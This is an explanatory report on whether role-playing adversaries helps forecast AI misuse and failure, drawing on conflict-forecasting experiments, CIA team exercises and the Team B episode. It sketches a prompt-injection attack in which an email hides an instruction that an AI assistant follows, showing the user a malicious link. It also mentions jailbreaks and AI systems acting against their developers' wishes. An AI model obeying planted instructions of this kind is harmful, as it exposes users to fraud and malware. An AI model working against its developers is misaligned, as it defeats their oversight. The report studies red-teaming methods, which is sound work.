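# Does playing the adversary help people anticipate AI misuse and failure?

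## What counts as playing the adversary, and as anticipating?

In red teaming, a group of people attacks its own organisation's plans, defences or products to find the weak points before an enemy does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s and, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, quickly through the AI industry, where red teams now test models before and after release.

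Such teams often hear the advice to think like an attacker. Whether that advice helps them predict what real attackers will do, or what will go wrong without an attacker, is a factual question, but it is harder to answer because sources define the terms differently. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US defence secretary, counts devil's advocates and even panels of outside advisers as red teams, alongside people who play the enemy. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines "red team" and "red cell" in a single entry, both as stand-ins for the adversary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) says that people confuse the two. By its definitions, a red team challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions, while a red cell takes on the viewpoint or persona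 of an adversary or some other key party.

In this report, a red team is a group whose job is to attack or challenge a system, plan or judgement from an opponent's side. The definition specifies an opponent because that is what matters for a question about prediction. A red cell is a small red team that works as one particular adversary or writes analysis from that adversary's viewpoint.

### The methods in an everyday case

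In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) asks how competitors would respond if a business lowered its prices. Suppose a café owner wants to cut the price of a coffee from £3 to £2.50 and worries about how the café across the road will react.

The easiest way to play the adversary is to sit alone and imagine being that person. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) gave that name to the familiar advice to stand in the other person's shoes. Its obvious risk is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary shares one's own worldview, goals and way of deciding. For example, someone who has savings and likes a quiet life may fail to anticipate what an adversary with a temper and a loan to repay would do.

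Simulated interaction needs other people, such as friends, to play both owners and perhaps the landlord of both premises. They read a short description of their roles and the situation, then interact in role until someone makes a decision. The forecast is whatever the person playing the rival decides. Armstrong advises choosing players who at least somewhat resemble the people they play. Green and Armstrong found that role thinking, or imagining the roles without acting them out, was barely more accurate than chance, while acting was nearly twice as accurate.

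Our owner could also set up a red cell. She would recruit two people who used to work for the rival, tell them what she knows about his rent, debts and suppliers, and ask them to write his plan for the next three months, with nobody playing her. The result depends heavily on whether these two can think like the rival. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide for security assessors, illustrates this with a diagram in which one team can model adversaries A and B and another can model only B, so anyone worried about adversary C needs a different team. A red team in the wider sense could look for any way that an opponent, whether the rival, a supermarket chain or a delivery app, might make the price cut backfire.

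Her business partner could act as devil's advocate by arguing against the price cut, whatever he thinks of it. The role began in the Catholic Church, where an official had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, according to the CIA article *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. A devil's advocate needs no opponent, so the partner could object that milk is about to get more expensive just as well as he could raise a point about the man across the road.

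In a checklist method, nobody plays the adversary. The café owner takes a fixed list of things that competitors do (match the price, start a loyalty card, stay open later, poach staff, complain to the landlord) and asks whether each could happen at her café. Security teams have much longer lists, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known tactics and techniques. In expert elicitation, she separately asks five people who have run cafés how probable it is that the rival will match her price within a month, and takes the middle answer. This method is structured because she asks everyone the same precise question and decides beforehand how to combine the answers.

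Real teams mix these methods. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. Its members imitate a person, such as a scammer, and they also map the tactics they use to ATT&CK and its AI counterpart, ATLAS, wherever they can. A comparison between "role-play" and "checklists" may therefore be comparing two mixtures, and it matters a good deal what each one includes.

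### Two activities called AI red teaming

The official definitions of AI red-teaming do not require anyone to play a particular adversary. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines it in *AI Red Teaming* as safety and security evaluation by a third party. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines it as adversarial probing of generative AI systems to reveal harms.

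Much of the work that fits these descriptions is probing a model for bad outputs. A tester tries one wording after another until the model produces something it should have refused. A risk manager interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) compared the job to moderating content in advance. Another interviewee received a list of keywords, and the team's discussions stayed within it. Testers can do this work without considering who would want the forbidden output or what they would do with it.

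The other activity is planning as a particular actor. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how red teams in computer security do this. They write down the goals, resources and habits of a specific attacker, or a type of attacker, and then try to attack as that person would. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer targeting someone whose AI assistant summarises their emails. In the simplest version, the scammer has no access to the model or the company's servers and can only send the victim an email. He hides an instruction in the text. The assistant has trouble telling its operator's instructions from the material it is reading, so it follows the hidden one and shows the victim a malicious link. When the victim clicks, the scammer steals data or installs malware.

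Much of the predictive value of playing an adversary comes from the adversary's limits. They rule out most of the attacks that a researcher could mount in a laboratory, including those computed from the model's internals, and leave the kind that a scammer could carry out. A prober who starts from the output has no such limits to narrow the search. Sinha and colleagues report a common criticism that research on "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its own safety rules, often ignores whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

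A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams shows how far the two activities have diverged. None of the AI papers reported preparing before the attack, scanning, or analyzing vulnerabilities. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the security papers did. Published papers are a poor sample of what companies do in private, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

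Majumdar and colleagues regard the drift as a loss, because red teaming once meant questioning a plan from its conception, and most AI teams now test something that already exists. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current exercises favour risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy. The bad outputs these exercises collect are good evidence of what a model will produce under pressure, but fairly indirect evidence of what people will do with it. An exercise can therefore succeed at eliciting bad outputs without testing whether playing the adversary helps people anticipate misuse.

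### Misuse and failure paths

Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person who intends harm or breaks its rules. The scammer's email is misuse, even though the user is the victim. A failure path is a sequence of events by which an AI system causes harm that no person intended. A red team would have no adversary to play if, for example, the same assistant dropped the word "not" when summarising a supplier's message, and the user then paid an invoice that the supplier had asked them to hold.

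Definitions of red-teaming tend to treat misuse and failure together. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), has red teams use "adversarial methods" to look for both misuse and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". To cover both, members of Microsoft's red team play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as adversaries.

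An AI system that acts on its own in ways its developers did not want is hard to classify as either misuse or failure. Sinha and colleagues point out that the software itself then takes the adversary's place, and that the nearest parallel in security is the disloyal insider. Such cases belong with the failure paths because no person intends the harm, though they still give a red team an adversary to play. A method could do well on misuse and badly on failure paths, or the reverse, and a single score for both would hide the difference.

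### Scoring a forecast

Anticipating can mean naming a harm, ranking it correctly or timing it correctly. The café owner names the right response if "he will match our price" is anywhere on her list. She ranks it correctly if it is above the things he was less likely to do, and times it correctly if she wrote "within a week" and he took five days. Naming is much the easiest. A list that puts the right answer thirty-seventh is little use to someone who can take only five precautions, and a correct warning about next year may be useless if the defence takes two years to build.

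The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities, with lower scores being better. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An expert who gave an event an 80% chance receives a penalty of 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't.

Most red teams produce lists without probabilities, and for lists two fractions are more useful:

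- **Coverage** is the share of the harms later observed that a method had named in advance.
- **Precision** is the share of the harms a method named that were later observed.

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI system. One team role-plays various attackers and names 20 kinds of misuse. A second team works through a checklist and names 40. Over the next two years, investigators observe 12 kinds of misuse. The role-players had named 6 of these, the checklist team had named 8, and 9 were on at least one list.

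| | Kinds named | Later observed | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20 | 6 | 6/12 = 50% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Checklist | 40 | 8 | 8/12 = 67% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Both together | 41 to 55 | 9 | 9/12 = 75% | 16% to 22% |

(The last row has a range because the example leaves open how many of the wrong guesses appear on both lists.)

The role-players had better precision and the checklist team had better coverage, but a company that already has the checklist needs to know what role-play added. The role-players got six correct answers and the checklist team got eight. The combined total was nine, so five were on both lists. Role-play added one kind of misuse that the checklist had missed, along with up to fourteen wrong guesses. The checklist added three that the role-players had missed, and neither team foresaw the remaining three.

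Whether that one extra hit was worth the effort depends on what it was, and it might have been the most damaging of the twelve. It also depends on whether a second afternoon with the same checklist, or a different one, might have turned up one more as well. A fair trial would give both teams the same hours and include some people with no method, since several of the twelve were probably obvious.

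The counts are also less certain than they look. If the scorer splits "fraud" into phishing, fake romances and cloned voices, the twelve become fourteen and every coverage figure changes. A predicted harm that nobody has observed may have happened unnoticed, or may happen next year, so precision can rise after the scoring ends. A team can also find only what its brief allows. Feffer, Qian and colleagues call risk coverage a design decision, and if the brief excludes a harm, whoever wrote the brief is responsible for the team missing it.

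Uptake means that those responsible acted on a warning. The Defense Science Board wanted a process in which leaders seriously consider a red team's output and can act on it in time, without having to accept all of it. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies, so even a perfect forecast can fail to change anything. If the invented company had built defences against two of the nine kinds of misuse on its lists, the other seven forecasts would have been correct but changed nothing. Uptake can also vary between companies. Sinha and colleagues cite a technique for extracting a model's training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it.

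### Hindsight, vagueness and warnings that work

The UK Ministry of Defence defines hindsight bias as convincing oneself, after an event, that one had accurately predicted it. For example, after a voice-cloning fraud makes the news, a red team might find the word "impersonation" in its two-year-old notes and count that as a successful prediction. The ministry's handbook also warns of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by its quality at the time. A team that gave a 10% chance to something that then happened was not necessarily wrong. Red teams can guard against hindsight bias by recording their predictions in a dated list that nobody can edit, and having judges match the entries to events without knowing which team wrote them.

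Predictions on a dated list can still be vague. "Criminals will use the system for fraud" is almost certain to come true, and a team that wrote only sentences like that would score well on both coverage and precision. A usable entry states who will do what, to whom and by when, in enough detail that a stranger could say it has not happened. Experimenters can avoid vagueness more easily because they can fix the possible answers beforehand and work out how often a guesser would be right. But strict scoring can miss useful forecasts. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) notes that a forecast can have value without being strictly accurate, and assesses usefulness as well as accuracy. If a team predicts a malicious link in an email and the scammer puts it in a calendar invitation, much the same defence might have stopped both.

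Warnings that work are the hardest to score, because the attacks they predict may never come. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit against its missile submarines, and the Defense Science Board singles it out as a successful red team. If the programme found a gap and the Navy closed it, no attack would come through that gap, and a scorer who counted attacks would record the warning as a false alarm. But a team whose predictions were simply wrong could also claim to have prevented the attacks. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to check whether the weakness was real, for instance by repeating the attack on an unrepaired version, and whether anyone repaired it because of the warning. Even if both are true, an adversary might never have used the weakness. The best evidence comes from places where nobody acted on the same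 warning, as with the flaw that OpenAI patched but that remained in Google's later models, because an investigator can at least see whether attackers use it.

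## Do people predict opponents better by playing them?

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran most of the experiments that directly address this question. They described real disputes to participants, usually with the names disguised, listed ways each dispute might have ended, and counted how often participants picked the real ending.

Green and Armstrong tested role thinking on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students to use it to predict the parties' decisions. The naval postgraduates were right in 31% of their 101 forecasts and the students in 33% of their 107. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the conflicts instead, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

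Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in eight conflicts. Twenty-three game theorists made 101 forecasts, and students using only their own judgement made 354. Both groups were right 31% of the time. Students who role-played the conflicts were right in 62% of 105 forecasts.

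| Conflict (percentage of forecasts correct) | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union seeks government money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company bids for a smaller rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
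| Steel company's managers consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The unaided students did much worse than chance on the artists, the footballers and the appliance maker, and much better than chance on the nurses and the Euphrates, so they were not simply guessing. They seem to have had firm ideas about how such disputes end, which were right in some cases and wrong in others. Acting beat unaided judgement in all eight conflicts, by an average of 44 percentage points in the three where the students had scored below chance and 23 points in the other five.

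Few people would have predicted this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided novices.

A team that uses role-playing should run it more than once. The most common answer among the role-playing groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. Repetition is also fairly cheap. Green (2002) estimated in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* that a role-play with six students costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time. Ten role-plays, plus the 40 hours it might take to write a good description of the dispute, would cost as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

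Structured analogies, a method without role-playing, also did fairly well. Experts recall similar past conflicts and how they ended, and an administrator derives a forecast from their answers. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) reported 45% accuracy for this method. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reported 46%, compared with 32% for experts who used no method. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one reached 60%. That is about as accurate as the role-players, but the 60% figure covers only the best-informed experts, while most of the role-players were students with no special knowledge of the dispute.

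Expertise helped very little without a method. Green (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. High-confidence forecasts in that study were right less often than low-confidence ones (28% compared with 41%), according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

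### Inside the nurses' dispute

The nurses had gone on strike because management was offering them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. The chief negotiators for both sides helped Green with the research. He divided 110 people, mostly students, into 22 groups of five, in which two people played managers, two played union representatives and one played a mediator. He asked most of them beforehand whether they would tend to side with the union or with management in a pay dispute, assigned them to that side, and made the undecided ones mediators.

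Each player read a description of one role, adopted it, and only then read about the dispute. The players wore badges with their characters' names and positions and introduced themselves in character. They could improvise as long as they stayed in role and kept to the facts they were given. The two sides arranged their own meetings, while the mediators discussed mediation elsewhere until their groups called for them. If the two sides hadn't settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator. This rule imitated the effect of an employment law that had just come into force at the time of the real strike.

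Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. They then chose which of three options on a questionnaire matched their settlement, and 18 of the 22 groups chose the compromise that was reached in the real dispute. Of 22 people who only read the material, 15 predicted that compromise. Acting helped less here than in most of the other conflicts, perhaps because a compromise is an unsurprising outcome for a strike.

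Two of the 22 groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Both groups bargained for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement. When Green asked how the talks would have ended if they had continued, both picked the real outcome, which counted as their forecast under his rules.

He tested casting more directly with the steel company, whose managers had to decide whether to buy no new plants, one or two. In eight groups he made a "natural leader" the chairman and someone good with numbers the finance director or chief planner. In the other nine he assigned the roles at random. Five groups of each kind reached the decision the company actually made. Seventeen groups are too few to reveal a modest difference, but the results don't support Armstrong's advice that players should resemble the people they play. That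 advice may matter more when the adversary is unlike anyone a student has experience of.

### Why acting might beat imagining

Green and Armstrong's explanation is that the more closely a method reproduces the situation, the more accurate its forecasts should be. In a dispute, each side's next move depends on the other's last one. Someone thinking through the nurses' talks alone has to imagine management's offer, the union's reply and management's answer to that, and a mistake at any step makes the later steps less accurate. In a simulated interaction, another person supplies the reply, and may be more stubborn or more easily offended than anyone expected.

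Playing roles also reproduces the bias of the people involved. Green describes an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues in which all participants read the same account of a legal dispute. Those who expected to represent the complainant and those who expected to represent the defendant gave different estimates of a fair judgment, because each side read the evidence in its own favour. Two players with opposing roles may show this bias without being asked to, while a neutral forecaster can easily forget how strongly it will affect the real parties.

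Extra time, group work and hints in the role descriptions do not seem to explain the role-players' accuracy. The role-players spent up to an hour on the steel company, compared with an average of 15 minutes for the unaided judges, but game theorists who spent longer on a conflict were no more accurate than those who hurried. The role-players also worked in groups, but collaboration did not help the experts who used structured analogies. *Predicting The Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (Armstrong and Hutcherson, 1989) compared role-playing with unaided opinion in three negotiations, and Green reports that giving role descriptions to the unaided judges made them no more accurate.

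Given these checks, interaction is the most likely cause, but the checks come from separate comparisons. A cleaner experiment would give all groups the same material and one hour, and have some discuss the dispute while others act it out.

Acting can also produce answers that the actors refuse to believe. In 1999 the New Zealand government split the rest of its former electricity monopoly into three companies, and Contact Energy, an existing private competitor, wanted to know how the new market would work. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They acted so differently from how they thought sensible managers would act that they ignored the results. One of the company's general managers later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, given after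 he knew what had happened.

### How far to trust the result

Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries (½⁸), so luck is a poor explanation. It is less clear how well the result applies to other conflicts. The 105 role-play forecasts all cover the same eight conflicts, and Green accepts that he cannot show those conflicts are typical. He chose them partly because information about them was easy to get.

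The lists of options are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to anticipate misuse. Every participant chose from a list that contained the real decision or something close to it, whereas a red team has no such list. In six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong drew up the list after the dispute had ended. The role-players in the nurses' and steel disputes had the options with them while they played, which may have steered them towards one of the listed outcomes. The experiments show that role-playing helps people choose between possible responses, but they don't show whether it helps people think of one that nobody has listed.

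The percentages also make the scoring look more clear-cut than it was. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. In three of the conflicts, including the nurses' dispute, most of them thought no option fully matched what had happened. One complained that the supposedly correct answer was "wishy-washy". The ranking was still the same on this measure. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from random choices.

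The published criticism mostly concerned game theory. In separate commentaries on the 2002 study, Goodwin and the team of Erev, Roth and colleagues suggested that game theorists might predict some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict: the takeover, the pay grade and the Euphrates. The game theorists scored 39% on these, up from 26% on the earlier five, but the role-players scored 63%. There was no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the study was more a test of people who know game theory than of the theory itself.

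The evidence also comes from a few closely connected researchers. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) defends Green's study, but Armstrong had supplied the role-play results for four of its six conflicts, three from joint or earlier work and one from his own experiments. He also discloses that, with the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong concedes that the experimenters expected role-playing to do best and might have influenced the participants. He doubts that they did, but he asks for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. Three years later, Green still knew of no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's.

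Armstrong's commentary also excluded the 2002 study's sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84% of the time in this case and the role-players 76%. Armstrong argued that the case did not belong because the other party, the drug's consumers, was absent, so there was no one to interact with. His reason is sensible, but he gave it after the results were in. Without the case, the game theorists' average falls from 37% to 28%, which is no better than chance.

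This discarded case may be the most relevant one for AI misuse, because a scammer who plans to abuse an AI assistant doesn't negotiate with its developer, and a red cell usually consists of several people playing one side. The people who played the drug company's board also played only one side, and they scored 76%, compared with 34% for unaided judges and 20% for chance. So playing a single party can work, at least when the players can argue with one another in role. But game theorists did slightly better without role-playing, and Green suggests this was because the real board acted in its own narrow interest, as their theory assumes. An adversary who only wants money may be predictable in the same way. This is a single case, though, and Armstrong had invented some of its details to make it more extreme.

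In all these disputes, the players also knew who the parties were, what they wanted and what they could do, as the café owner does with the man across the road. A company that releases an AI system to millions of people may not know which of them will misuse it, and playing a scammer well doesn't help if the person who misuses it is a jealous husband. For harm that nobody intends, teams can use other exercises, such as the premortem, in which they suppose that a project has failed and explain why.

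### Taking a perspective and getting one

Independent evidence about imagining, as opposed to playing, comes from psychology experiments on a simpler task. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better after trying to see things from that person's point of view. The researchers first described some of the tests to 336 online workers, about two-thirds of whom predicted that perspective-taking would improve accuracy.

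In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion shown by faces, eyes or postures, or watched short videos and decided whether a smile was genuine or an answer was a lie. Roughly half of the 1,103 people in the main comparison were told to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", and the rest received no special instruction. The perspective-takers reported trying harder to adopt the other person's viewpoint, so they had apparently followed the instruction. They were less accurate than the others by about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, only a few of the separate comparisons showed this deficit clearly and one pointed the other way, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction did not help.

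Taking the other person's perspective also didn't consistently help in the later experiments, where people predicted the tastes and opinions of friends, partners and spouses. In the last experiment, some participants could find out the other person's views by talking to them, and accuracy rose. Eyal and colleagues call this getting perspective rather than taking it.

They also found that perspective-taking did reduce egocentrism, the everyday form of mirror-imaging. But someone who stops assuming that an adversary is like her has to replace that assumption with another, which may be no more accurate. Married couples in an earlier study would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. In another study, people who took their opponent's viewpoint in a competitive negotiation overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A red team that made the same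 mistake would fill its list with attacks too ruthless for most real attackers, which would lower its precision.

Reading emotions from photographs differs greatly from predicting an attack, and Eyal and colleagues say that they may have missed the setting in which perspective-taking works. Still, they used different tasks from Green and Armstrong and also found no benefit from imagination alone. Their explanation, that accuracy requires new information, may also explain why simulated interaction succeeded. Although the players learn nothing new about the real nurses, they learn how a person in the other role responds to an actual offer, which they could not have learned by thinking alone.

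The café owner could ask her rival what he plans to do, though he might lie. Attackers are harder to ask. The nearest substitutes for asking them are probably outside sources such as former offenders, seized messages and records of past attacks. A team that relies on imagination may not notice that it needs these sources. According to *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer what others think, people seem largely unable to tell when their method is working.

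### What the attacker's part does to a group

Playing the adversary also changes how people work together. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA set up an exercise called Project Looking Glass to find a better way to anticipate terrorists who use technology. *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community* (Ferringer, 2024) describes how red teams of engineers and scientists planned attacks while playing terrorists, and blue teams of intelligence and law enforcement officers tried to uncover the plots. The red players first spent a day immersed in the ideology, outlook and aims of the groups they would play. One of them, Mike Mears, then the CIA's chief of human capital, recalled, "I started to think like bin Laden."

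Psychologists had come to watch the red teams, which worked very well together. Members took stock of what everyone knew, down to their hobbies, deferred to whoever knew most about a subject, and worked through their breaks. The blue teams soon became the bigger concern. Two sent more than 150 requests for information in a week. One tracked its requests in a spreadsheet of over 20 pages but hardly discussed what the answers meant. When a computer scientist offered her view of the terrorists' cyber tactics, a teammate replied, "Honey, let us handle this." The blue teams struggled to detect the plots.

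Woolley's *Playing Offense vs. Defense* (2011) reports observations of eight counterterrorism teams. Four defended and four plotted as terrorists, all with the same threat information, according to CBS News' *To Manage Better, Think Like a Terrorist*. The defenders saw their opponents as capable of anything and tried to consider every possibility. One remarked, "The more I read, the less confidence I have in what we concluded." The attackers saw their opponents as weak, realised that any of several plots would do, and quickly settled on one. They also enjoyed themselves more and needed reminding to stop for lunch. Ferringer relies on Woolley's paper for much of her account of Looking Glass, so the two should count as one body of evidence.

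The role should not be credited with all of this. The red players in Looking Glass shared a scientific background, while the blue teams brought together agencies with a history of mistrust. Defenders also had the harder task, because they had to worry about every plan that could work, while attackers needed only one. Woolley based her explanation on watching the teams and did not test it on them.

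*The effects of team strategic orientation on team process* (2013) tested this in the laboratory, first with 80 teams and then with 92 on a different task. Teams with a defensive outlook again saw the problem as broader and searched more widely for information. This helped them make better decisions when the crucial facts lay outside the team, while offensive teams did better when their members already held those facts between them. This suggests that an attacker's outlook suits skilled hackers looking for a way into a system they know well. It suits them less when they need to know what fraudsters are currently doing, because that information lies outside the team. Teams also changed their search habits more readily when they moved from offence to defence than the other way round, which is a modest reason for a team that must do both to attack first.

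Good teamwork and a vivid plan don't show that a real attacker would choose that plan. The red teams' ease in settling on a plot even counts against it as a forecast, because if many plots would have worked, real terrorists had many to choose from and perhaps different reasons for choosing. A day of immersion may make an engineer feel like bin Laden without making his decisions more realistic. The blue teams had to uncover the red teams' plots, so guessing every one correctly would have shown only that they could predict what American scientists do when asked to act as terrorists.

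## How well have intelligence red cells judged real adversaries?

The blue teams in Project Looking Glass only had to outguess other Americans. Intelligence agencies have also asked small teams to write judgements about real foreign leaders. Historians can sometimes check those judgements decades later, once archives open and former officers start to talk. They have checked Team B, a panel of outside experts who reassessed Soviet nuclear forces in 1976, more thoroughly than any other team.

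Few of these teams were red cells in the strict sense. Team B tried to describe how Soviet leaders saw the world, but nobody on it played a Soviet leader.

### Team B and the Soviet Union

Every year the US intelligence agencies jointly produced an estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, thought the drafters were underrating the Soviet Union, and in August 1975 it asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

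*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes three B teams. One studied missile accuracy, another air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one usually called "Team B". Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the members were asked to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official drafters thought. The organisers deliberately chose people who already took a darker view of those aims, and gave them twelve weeks. The Senate committee concluded that this choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

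Team B mainly accused American analysts of mirror-imaging. It argued that they relied on photographs and intercepted signals, neglected what Soviet officers wrote about strategy, and used American ideas in their place. According to Team B, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, as Americans did, and wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

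According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, official US estimators in 1964 expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The estimators had mistakenly attributed to Moscow an American theory that a few hundred launchers would be enough for deterrence. The United States also wanted deterrence and was building more than 1,000, so they would have done better to expect the Soviets to copy what Americans did.

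The agencies' own staff checked Team B's criticisms against the estimates made since 1960. In their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they accepted the charge of mirror-imaging and agreed that analysts had made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking. They thought much less of what Team B offered instead, which they called "asserted, not documented".

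Garthoff later compared Team B's specific claims with what happened.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The official forecast of a small programme was too low | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | The Soviets might convert it to intercontinental range | They converted none |
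| Finding submarines without using sound | The Soviets might already have working systems | The threat did not arise |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was not holding it back | Leaders had just slowed it, and did not speed it up for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had worked on CIA estimates and later helped negotiate arms control with Moscow, so he was hardly neutral, though that doesn't change the number of bombers.

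Team B's assessment of the Soviet Backfire bomber shows how the team reasoned. CIA analysts thought the Soviets had built the Backfire for targets in Europe and China. Team B admitted that much of the evidence fitted this view: the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, their crews had done little refuelling in the air, and the bombers flew fairly short missions. But every Backfire the Americans had seen was equipped for refuelling, so it could in principle reach the United States. The team added that the Americans themselves planned to use a bomber with an even shorter range, the FB-111, against Soviet targets. Here the team inferred Soviet intentions from American habits, the same mistake it accused the CIA of making.

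On submarines, Team B made its theory almost impossible to refute, because it apparently took even the failure to find a Soviet detection system as confirmation of the threat. The Soviets had done a great deal of research on detecting American missile submarines by means other than sound, but American intelligence had found no working system. Team B called the absence of one "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some already.

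Team B and the official analysts both overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land. For the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the agencies estimated about 470 metres. After Team B's challenge, they generally used about 400 metres. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet documents to show that the real figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the revision had moved the agencies further from the truth. The Senate committee had nevertheless praised the technical teams for a constructive exchange with the official analysts, though it was assessing the process and declined to say whose estimates were correct.

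Intentions are harder to check. Podvig reports that senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War strongly supported the view that their country had not sought the ability to win by striking first. Documents also support this view, showing that after a long internal argument, Soviet leaders chose to put missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack and allow them to retaliate. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general recalls a 1972 exercise at which briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story suggests that Brezhnev didn't expect to win a nuclear war, but it is one man's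 memory, and former officers have reasons to make their side look peaceful.

Team B was right to stop assuming that Soviet leaders were like Americans, but it overcorrected by assuming that they were relentless, much as the negotiators in the psychology experiments overestimated their opponents' selfishness. Nobody on the team had the job of asking whether the official view was too gloomy. Garthoff thinks the agencies needed an imaginative "Team C", since within ten years a weakening Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to end the arms race. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence failures recommended more contrarian analysis, but criticised Team B for being contrarian only in the hard-line direction.

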